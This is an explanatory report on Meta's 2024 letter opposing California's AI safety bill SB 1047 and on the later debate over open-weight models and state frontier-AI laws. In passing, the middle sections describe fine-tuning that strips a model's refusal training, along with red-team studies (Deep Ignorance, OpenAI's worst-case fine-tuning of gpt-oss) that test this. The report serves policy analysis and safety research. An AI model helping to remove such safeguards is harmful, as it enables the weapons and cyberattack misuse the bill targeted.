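# Meta's 2024 letter opposing California's AI safety bill SB 1047

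## The bill and the letter

In June 2024, Meta wrote to California State Senator Scott Wiener to oppose Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), his proposal to impose safety duties on developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models. Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president of policy and deputy chief privacy officer, wrote the letter. His main objection was that the bill held developers responsible for what other people did with a model after its release, and so would discourage companies from releasing models openly. This mattered more to Meta than to most of its rivals because it gave its Llama models away. The legislature passed an amended bill that summer, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

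### Open-weight models and Llama

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusting them until its predictions improve. When training ends, the developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send in questions, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or it can publish the file. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. Meta, like most people in the 2024 debate, called such models "open source".

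A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch how customers use it, block an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the model, it can do none of this with copies on other people's computers. People who download the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change how it behaves. This takes far less computing power than the original training. Most fine-tuning is harmless (a firm might adapt a model to its own customer service records), but it can also remove safety training. Meta trained Llama to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, scams and bomb-making, but Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that the company probably could not stop someone from downloading a model and training it not to refuse.

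Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported in August that people had downloaded it 20 million times, by Meta's count. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* put downloads of all Llama models at more than 300 million and described Meta as having gone further than its competitors in opening up its language model. Any company could adapt Llama for free, for a chatbot or another use, and startups built on such models to keep their costs down. Llama therefore reached many of its users through outside developers whom Meta did not supervise. A law that attached duties to copies of a model would have burdened Meta more than a company that mostly sold access through its own servers.

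### What SB 1047 required in June 2024

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act in February 2024. The state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly then began to revise it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, gives the clearest picture of the bill at that stage. It prints the bill with the amendments the committee wanted.

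The bill applied to very few developers. A model was a "covered model" only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, apart from an inflation adjustment. The duties fell on the "developer", normally whoever carried out the initial training. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model on a large enough scale would take over responsibility for the result. A startup that downloaded a model and built an ordinary product on it was not a developer under the bill.

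In mid-2024, none of Meta's released models met these thresholds. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold computing power, and an Associated Press story, ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*, reported that no model had reached the $100 million mark as of July. Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, released on July 23, came closer to the computing threshold. The company's technical paper on the Llama 3 models put its training at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 percent of the threshold. A common rule of thumb, six operations for each parameter and each word fragment of training text, gives the same figure (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). According to the paper, this was almost fifty times the computing power used for the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta had released a year before.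 A successor would have needed only about 2.6 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B to cross the threshold, so Meta had good reason to think in June 2024 that the bill would apply to its next generation of models.

The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone to make or use;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
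- harm on the same scale from a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did them;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Harm that came from information a model gave out did not count if the public could already get that information elsewhere.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative of one, that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The bill defined reasonable assurance only as something short of full or practical certainty. The protocol also had to name specific tests, describe them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, explain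 how they accounted for later modifications, and state when the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and send a copy of the protocol to the Frontier Model Division.

Before releasing the model or putting it to commercial or public use, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and make sure, as far as was reasonable, that others could trace the model's actions back to it. From 2028, an accredited outside auditor would also have to certify compliance. After release, the developer had to submit a yearly certification under penalty of perjury and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

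The bill's strongest provision barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it commercially or publicly, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a "covered model derivative" could cause or enable a critical harm. The committee had strengthened this rule because the earlier text used the word "refrain", which the committee worried arguably required developers only to try their best to avoid such releases.

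The bill's definition of a derivative mattered a great deal to open-weight developers. It covered unmodified copies, copies combined with other software or stripped of safeguards, and copies fine-tuned below the bill's computing limit. The duties to provide security and report incidents applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled, but the ban on release and the protocol's promise of reasonable assurance had no such limit. A company in Meta's position therefore had to consider, before publishing a model, what strangers might later turn it into. Understanding AI concluded that the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private.

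The shutdown duty had alarmed open-source developers more than any other part of the bill, and the committee narrowed it. A full shutdown now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee explained that developers could build the capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, and that the models people downloaded would contain no kill switch. It cited the change as one reason for its view that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", along with the high cost threshold and the fact that large developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments. The change seems to answer the worry about shutdowns, since a copy on someone else's computer fell outside the duty, but it did not soften the ban on release.

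The state Attorney General would enforce the bill and could ask a court for an injunction, a full shutdown, deletion of the model and its weights, or damages for the people harmed. These remedies were available only after actual harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue, according to GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story. The enforcement provisions were not final, because Wiener had agreed to restructure them with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

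### Sherman's letter

The full letter does not appear to be publicly available, so this report relies on the passages that journalists quoted. The fullest account, the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, describes a five-page document setting out "significant concerns". According to the newspaper, Meta had never before publicly attacked state-level AI regulation.

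Sherman probably wrote the letter on June 25, 2024. The Washington Examiner reported that it went out on a Tuesday, and The Markup placed it in June. The 25th was the last Tuesday of the month, but neither outlet gave the date. The exact date would help show which version of the bill Sherman was responding to. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), which lists the bill's printed versions, shows amended texts on June 5, June 20 and July 3. A letter of June 25 would have addressed the June 20 version, which followed the committee hearing by two days and most likely included the narrower shutdown duty. A letter from earlier in the month would have addressed a text with a much less clear definition of shutdown. None of the quoted passages identifies the version.

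Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of advancing "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models", but objected to the bill's approach. In a sentence the Associated Press quoted, Sherman wrote that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe", endanger the open-source models that startups and small businesses rely on, "rely on standards that do not exist" and "introduce regulatory fragmentation". The Associated Press described the letter as one to lawmakers, while other outlets named Wiener as the recipient, but the sentence is consistent with the other passages reporters quoted.

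The surviving passages support some of these four claims much better than others. The claim about missing standards has the most detail, all of it from the Washington Examiner. Sherman objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", and wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill called for, since industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. The same article includes the complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and the argument that the bill would discourage one of the main ways small firms take part in AI development.

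Tech Brew's *California's AI safety bill has divided the tech industry* best explains the open-source objection. In it, Sherman argued that the bill held developers responsible for "downstream harms" even when the harm came from how someone used a model rather than how the developer built it, making developers "liable for scenarios they are not best positioned to prevent". The San Francisco Chronicle quoted a shorter version of the point, that the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers", and reported Meta's warning that the bill would push companies out of California. The Markup, in a story from CalMatters, quoted Sherman's prediction that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and reported the argument that it would discourage the release of models like Llama.

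These articles report almost none of the reasoning behind two of the four claims. None of them quotes Sherman's reasons for thinking the bill would make AI less safe or explains what the letter meant by regulatory fragmentation. The letter may well have argued both points at length over its five pages. The one-sentence summary does not name liability for downstream harms, although that liability connects the bill to the threat to open-source models.

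Wiener replied the same day in a statement that the Washington Examiner also reported. "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing," the senator said of the bill. Wiener was "grateful" for feedback and promised to keep talking to people on different sides, but warned that some in the technology sector were "opposed to any and all forms of AI regulation". The claim about startups was true for nearly all of them, though the bill did not exempt a startup with enough money to train a covered model. The claim about open sourcing was also true in that the bill had no separate rule against publishing weights. But Wiener's two sentences did not address Sherman's complaint that developers would withhold models if they were held responsible for what other people did with the copies.

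## Should a developer answer for misuse of a released model?

Meta could not monitor or recall a model after publishing its weights, so SB 1047 would have required the company to make the right decision on the day of release for every later use and every modified copy the bill covered. This is the strongest form of Sherman's complaint about liability for harms that developers are badly placed to prevent. Google, which kept its best models on its own servers, raised a similar concern in a letter, according to Tech Brew. In a passage printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce made the moral case that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm", because a developer could not foresee or block every use.

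Understanding AI compared the bill to a rule making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would turn a truck into a bomb. A future model might help attackers do $500 million of damage while helping far more defenders secure their systems. In July 2024 it was unclear whether a developer could cite those benefits in its defense, so cautious company lawyers would probably advise Meta to keep any model above the bill's thresholds private.

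However, Sherman overstated the liability. Taken literally, the sentence in the letter describes strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. The bill instead required the Attorney General to show that a developer had violated one of its duties, and the duty to prevent misuse covered only critical harms.

### The supporters' replies

Senator Wiener's main reply was that developers already faced broader liability than the bill would create. The argument appears in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener's July 1 letter to two opponents of the bill, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already allowed anyone harmed by a model of any size to sue its developer. SB 1047 would allow only the Attorney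 General to sue, and only over the most expensive models.

This is a good answer to people who thought the bill invented liability for AI developers, but it leaves out what the bill added. Tort law mostly operates after an injury, whereas SB 1047 set duties before training and before release, and prohibited some releases. It also preserved existing grounds for suing, so a developer would have faced the new liability on top of the old. The committee's June version allowed civil penalties for violations that had harmed nobody, contrary to Wiener's statement that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred.

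Supporters and opponents both compared AI companies with carmakers. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told the San Francisco Chronicle, in the story GovTech reprinted, that technology should be treated like a car whose seat belts failed. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill was more like blaming carmakers for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. The better comparison depends on where the danger comes from. Banafa's fits better if a model already contains the knowledge needed to make a pathogen and only its training to refuse keeps people from getting it. Someone who removes the refusals then exposes a danger that the developer built and could have tested for. Midha's comparison fits better if the person modifying the model adds the knowledge.

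There is also a practical reason to put some of the duty on developers. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly deter someone planning mass murder, and very few attackers could pay for $500 million of damage. The developer is the last party who can act before copies of the model spread.

Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop certain open releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped Meta's models, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Wiener took a softer line in Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), a podcast interview for the legal publication Lawfare, saying that he supported open source but would not exempt it, because open models could also do harm. The two sides partly agreed about what the bill would do to the most dangerous models, but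 disagreed about how many models would be that dangerous and whether a developer could tell in advance.

### The committee's fine-tuning example

Under the bill, a model became someone else's responsibility once it was modified beyond a certain limit. An earlier version set this limit at 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. The committee's June version replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30 percent of the 10^26 threshold for a covered model. The two rules gave similar results for a model just above that threshold. For a model trained with ten times as much computing power, the fixed limit was only 3 percent of the original training, so the change reduced what developers of the largest models had to answer for.

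Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that a model someone had fine-tuned "to a significant degree" became "effectively someone else's model". The committee used OpenAI's GPT-4 to show how much fine-tuning could take place before that happened. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). OpenAI said a model's behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated these at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data.

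If a model exactly at the bill's threshold had also been trained on 13 trillion tokens, someone could fine-tune it on almost 4 trillion more before taking over responsibility from the original developer. That is nearly twenty million times the amount that begins to change a model's behavior. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across this range: "It is not clear that this is possible." It kept the fine-tuning threshold but let the proposed Frontier Model Division change it starting in 2027 as evidence came in.

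This is some of the best support for Meta's objection, particularly since it came from a committee that favored the bill. But the numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it was. The bill required reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee. A small amount of fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing requests also does not necessarily teach it anything dangerous. A developer can remove the refusals itself before release and test what the model can then do. The developer cannot anticipate the effect of trillions of tokens of data it has never seen, but few people could afford that much training. Understanding AI estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, which puts 3 × 10^25 at about $30 million.

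Later research has made some progress on safeguards that survive modification. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, leaving less dangerous knowledge for a fine-tuner to uncover. Their models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, far more than earlier safeguards had, although they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The models were small, and by the usual rule of thumb the test used less than one two-millionth of the computing power set as the bill's fine-tuning threshold. The result is encouraging for tampering that uses little computing power, but it doesn't show whether the method would withstand much larger efforts.

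OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before publishing its weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned version still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and the company went ahead with the release. SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to do similar testing, which at least one large company has now found practical.

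### The shutdown dispute

Many opponents claimed that the shutdown duty alone would ban open models, since nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. They had some reason to worry before the June hearing. The bill then limited the duty to machines controlled by the developer or a computing cluster's operator, but it added an exception about licenses that the Chamber of Commerce called "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The committee's narrower definition removed most of that worry.

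The June wording still did not mention control in its separate entry for the covered model itself. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), added it there. On August 11, Senator Wiener wrote in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) to Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman who had criticized the bill, that a developer who had open-sourced a model no longer had to be able to shut it down. The final text supports this claim.

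Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* called the rule a special exemption for open models and said it might be a serious security problem. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, its developer would have no duty to stop the copies and no way to do so. The final bill required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, but this would not have affected people running a model on their own machines. The exemption made the decision to release a model more important, because it was the developer's last chance to prevent harm.

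### The duty in the final bill

Wiener amended the bill again in August. The table compares the committee's June version with the text the legislature passed.

| | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Ban on release | Unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "can cause or enable" a critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one |
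| Point at which a fine-tuner becomes the developer | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10 percent of development cost, excluding labor, then up to 30 percent; no harm needed | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then up to 30 percent; only after harm or with an imminent threat |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or with an imminent threat | No such condition in the bill |

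Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Mowshowitz argued that this standard weighs costs against benefits, which would partly answer the truck comparison. The final bill required courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. An open-weight developer such as Meta might still have worried about the comparison with other companies, because a closed competitor could point to monitoring and account bans that Meta could not impose on downloaded copies.

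The bill kept its ban on release alongside the new standard. As worded, the ban depended on whether an unreasonable risk remained, with no exception for a developer who had taken reasonable care. A court might have treated the two tests as nearly the same, since reasonable care would often mean withholding such a model. But under the text, Meta could have done everything reasonable to make a model safe and still been barred from publishing it.

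The word "materially" dealt more directly with misuse. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, explained that with this change the original developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. The final bill did not define "materially", but it covered harms only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled them. That protected Meta when its model made little difference, but not when the model gave an attacker a capability that was otherwise unavailable.

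Calvin presented the $10 million threshold as protection for the open-source ecosystem. It did protect people who fine-tuned models, since anyone who spent less had none of a developer's duties. It is less clear that it helped Meta, because a higher threshold for fine-tuners could leave the original developer responsible for more modified models. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, read the amendment that way.

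The final bill, however, counted a fine-tuned copy as a covered model derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out cheap fine-tuning, including the 200,000-token case in the committee's example. Once the price of 3 × 10^25 operations fell below $10 million, no fine-tuned copy could have met both conditions until the state changed the computing limit. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have refused to read the clause so literally. Even on the literal reading, Meta would have kept some responsibility for cheap modifications. The protocol still had to explain how the developer tested for the risks of later changes, and the Attorney General could have argued that releasing the original model materially enabled the harm.

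The August limits on penalties were a real concession. For a model with $100 million of computing cost, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million, and only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. But even bodily harm to one person or damage to property would have been enough. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap these at a share of computing cost. Meta could not have used a license to pass its liability on to the people who downloaded Llama, because the final bill made such terms void.

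The final text made injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, available under looser terms by dropping the June version's condition of harm or an imminent threat. Calvin wrote that injunctions were already hard to get under existing California law, because a plaintiff had to show a threat of irreparable injury. Against an open-weight developer, though, an injunction would be most useful before release, because no court order could recall the copies afterward.

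*Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, argued that the amendments had left the main problem in place because the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. That description is fair, since Meta would still have had to judge in advance what strangers might do with a model and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. The coalition also quoted members of Congress who argued that no developer could reasonably be expected to have complete control over how people used its products, but the final bill did not require complete control. By August, Sherman's claim that developers would be liable regardless of how they built a model was much weaker, but the concern about having to judge the risk before release remained.

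### Meta's releases without the law

The Markup reported Meta's prediction that developers would be less likely to release open models if they feared being held responsible for how other people used them. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody could test this directly, though Meta's later decisions show what the company did without the threat of SB 1047.

Meta continued to publish weights at first. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and held back a larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. Based on Meta's published parameter and token counts, Scout, the more heavily trained of the two, used about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4 percent of the bill's threshold. SB 1047 would not have covered either model, although in 2024 Meta's next generation had seemed likely to exceed the threshold.

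By then Meta had also adopted a voluntary rule similar to the one it had opposed. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 committed the company not to release a model it judged to pose a high risk of catastrophic cyberattacks or of chemical or biological weapons, unless safeguards reduced the risk. No Attorney General could challenge that judgment in court, but the framework suggests that Meta objected less to withholding dangerous models than to being legally required to do so.

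In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in the essay *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns. He also told investors that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without publishing the weights. It offered the model through its own app and website and gave selected partners a private preview of the API. The company said it hoped to open-source future versions.

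By this time, California had an AI safety law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, passed in 2025. It required the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. It did not include SB 1047's ban on release. Zuckerberg gave safety and competition as his reasons.

Meta kept a leading model closed even without the liability it had warned about. SB 1047 could still have discouraged releases that Meta or others would otherwise have made, so this does not refute Sherman's prediction. But it makes the prediction less useful as an argument against the bill, because the veto did not secure the open releases that Meta had said were at stake. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, had told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from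 overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Although the bill failed, the best open-weight models were Chinese by late 2026.

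## The letter's objections on safety, standards, small firms and state law

### Openness and safety

Journalists quoted Sherman's claim that SB 1047 would "make the AI ecosystem less safe" but not the reasoning behind it. Other opponents made a similar case in detail. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that build or host open software and models, wrote to Senator Wiener that researchers, civil society groups and regulators could test open models more easily than closed ones. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* said that open models had been essential to safety research and to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

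Customers of a closed model can usually only send it questions and read the replies. Researchers who have the weights can also examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it to see which safeguards break, and repeat a test years later on the same version. They don't need the developer's permission for any of this. Supporters of open models hope that outsiders will find flaws the developer's staff missed, as they often do with open-source software.

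The comparison with software is weaker once someone has found a flaw. Users of an open-source program protect themselves by installing the corrected version its maintainers publish. Meta could publish a corrected Llama too, but an attacker would keep the old one. Outside scrutiny therefore works well against flaws that hurt a model's own users, such as a tendency to write insecure code, because those users want the correction. It helps much less against a dangerous capability that an attacker wants to keep. CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* reported a warning from cybersecurity experts that widely available AI tools would especially help low-level criminals who had lacked the skill or money for serious attacks.

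Meta returned to the safety argument in July 2026, when it became one of the 25 original signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that the list had grown to 235 by early August, and thought the letter was meant to prevent federal limits on open models. The signatories wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

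The signatories also conceded their opponents' main point, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" rather than a prohibition. That approach would be reasonable for fraud or deepfakes, but it fits badly with the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because a government that waited for a mass-casualty attack could not withdraw the model afterward. This letter supplies the argument missing from the quoted parts of Sherman's letter, but it adds little evidence and gives no figures on flaws found or attacks prevented. Meta signed it three months after launching Muse Spark with closed weights.

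Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about the use of AI models in cyberattacks and biological attacks. But Willison also quoted Anthropic as saying it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

SB 1047 would have left researchers free to study every model already released and every future open model below its thresholds. The June version also required outside audits from 2028, although one auditor is a poor substitute for thousands of independent researchers. The bill could still have made AI less safe if cautious lawyers had kept many harmless frontier models closed, because researchers would have lost access to the newest systems, which they understand least. Keeping the weights private is safer when a model could help someone kill large numbers of people. Sherman's claim therefore depends on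 how many harmless models companies would have withheld, and none of the quoted passages includes an estimate.

### Testing standards

Sherman's complaint about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" had support from outside the industry. House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly on August 19, 2024, that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected in particular to the duty to name tests that would provide reasonable assurance about modified copies. They pointed out that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. In making this comparison they overlooked how few harms the bill covered, but they sensibly asked the legislature to explain what reasonable assurance required, beyond saying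 that it was less than certainty.

Wiener replied that the large developers had already promised to do this testing. He told the San Francisco Chronicle, in the story GovTech reprinted, that "opaque voluntary compliance" was not enough and that the bill would only hold them to their word. Meta was one of seven companies that pledged to the White House in July 2023 to test their systems before release, including for biological and cybersecurity risks. In May 2024, a month before Sherman's letter, it also joined the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. Those companies promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

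These promises are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody knew how to test for such risks. But a company that tests voluntarily decides what counts as a good enough result. Under SB 1047 the developer would still have chosen the tests, but the Attorney General could have argued in court that they were inadequate, and there was no accepted benchmark for what result would satisfy a judge. The August change to reasonable care helped somewhat, since a court can compare a company's testing with its competitors' even without a formal standard.

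By late 2026, state laws had made written safety plans a normal obligation for the largest developers, but had not set a standard those plans must meet. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework", although the New York and Illinois requirements have not yet taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists risk thresholds, review before deployment and protection of model weights among the ten topics an Illinois framework must address. The companies write their own frameworks and set the thresholds in them.

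Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. In September 2026 California passed a law under which a state agency will approve organizations to evaluate AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to decide what qualifies an organization to do this, and California has not yet settled what a developer's tests should show.

Federal testing was still voluntary. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a White House executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with the government before release, so that officials could assess national security and cybersecurity risks. That month two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, with its own voluntary testing program. It would also have required large developers to hire licensed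 auditors, who might have to file a new report if a model's unexpected abilities cast doubt on an earlier favorable finding. This is sensible because a model can pass a test when the testers did not find a way to draw out a dangerous ability.

The two members followed the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Auditors of the very largest developers would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about that.

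Sherman's statement that there were no benchmarks for the required testing is now partly out of date, because developers have practical examples to follow, such as OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it. But the complaint about missing standards was largely justified, since two years after the letter the leading federal bill still left the minimum requirements for an official to write.

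### Startups and free models

Sherman wrote that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". He was referring to the supply of free models, but some founders also feared that the state would regulate them directly. One was Carlos Gaitan, chief executive of Benchmark Labs, a San Diego company that makes AI weather forecasts. According to the Chronicle, he said at a news conference that as the company's models grew, he could be liable if an arsonist used a forecast to start a fire. The bill would not have covered Benchmark Labs unless it spent more than $100 million on computing to train a single model.

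Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face raised a better version of this worry, writing that startups and universities would soon pass the bill's computing threshold as computing became cheaper. But a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million, and falling prices would have made that condition harder to meet. In 2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. If the price halved, a model of that size would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer cover it. A developer would have to use 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the cost threshold again.

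Under SB 1047, a startup with enough investment to train a $100 million model would have had the same duties as Meta. Later laws in California, New York and Illinois impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, although smaller developers of frontier models must still publish some information and report serious incidents.

The $100 million threshold did nothing about the indirect loss that Sherman described, because it exempted the startup but not the company that supplied its model. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described the startups' "ultimate fear" as companies like Meta closing off their models to reduce liability. It also quoted Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI institute, who called the proposal "troubling" and thought it might protect big technology companies.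 (The institute receives some funding from such companies, including Google.)

It is less clear how much startups would have lost. They could have kept using every model already released, and new ones below the thresholds. Meta and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter described open models as a way to run "efficient, specialized models" for most work and save the largest models for the hardest problems. A startup that works this way could manage without the largest open models, at least for a while. But developers also use large models to train smaller ones, a technique called distillation, so the loss of large open models could eventually affect startups that never ran one.

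Startups also had suppliers other than Meta. The Markup reported in August 2024 that three of the six best open models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, came from China. But CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had considered restricting American access to Chinese open models. A startup that builds on someone else's free model can lose its supply for many reasons, including a change of business strategy like the one behind Muse Spark. SB 1047 would have added another reason, so this part of Meta's argument was sound even though the bill exempted almost every startup.

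### Conflicting state rules

Sherman's warning about "regulatory fragmentation" was a prediction about what other states would do, since California would have been the first to regulate frontier models and had no similar state law to conflict with. Wiener told startup founders that California should act because he had no confidence that the federal government would. He pointed to the state's 2018 privacy law, which he said had set a powerful standard without driving companies away, despite similar warnings.

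New York came close to proving Sherman right. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred companies from deploying frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 53, signed into law that September, contained no such ban. If Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the New York bill unchanged, it could have barred a company from deploying a model that California's law allowed it to release.

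Hochul instead negotiated changes with the legislature before signing the bill in December. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The technology industry had also pressed for changes, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed the amendments, which replaced the original text with one modeled on California's law. They removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

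Illinois followed in July 2026 with a third law on the same model. The main differences are in reporting, penalties and audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Yearly revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
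| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

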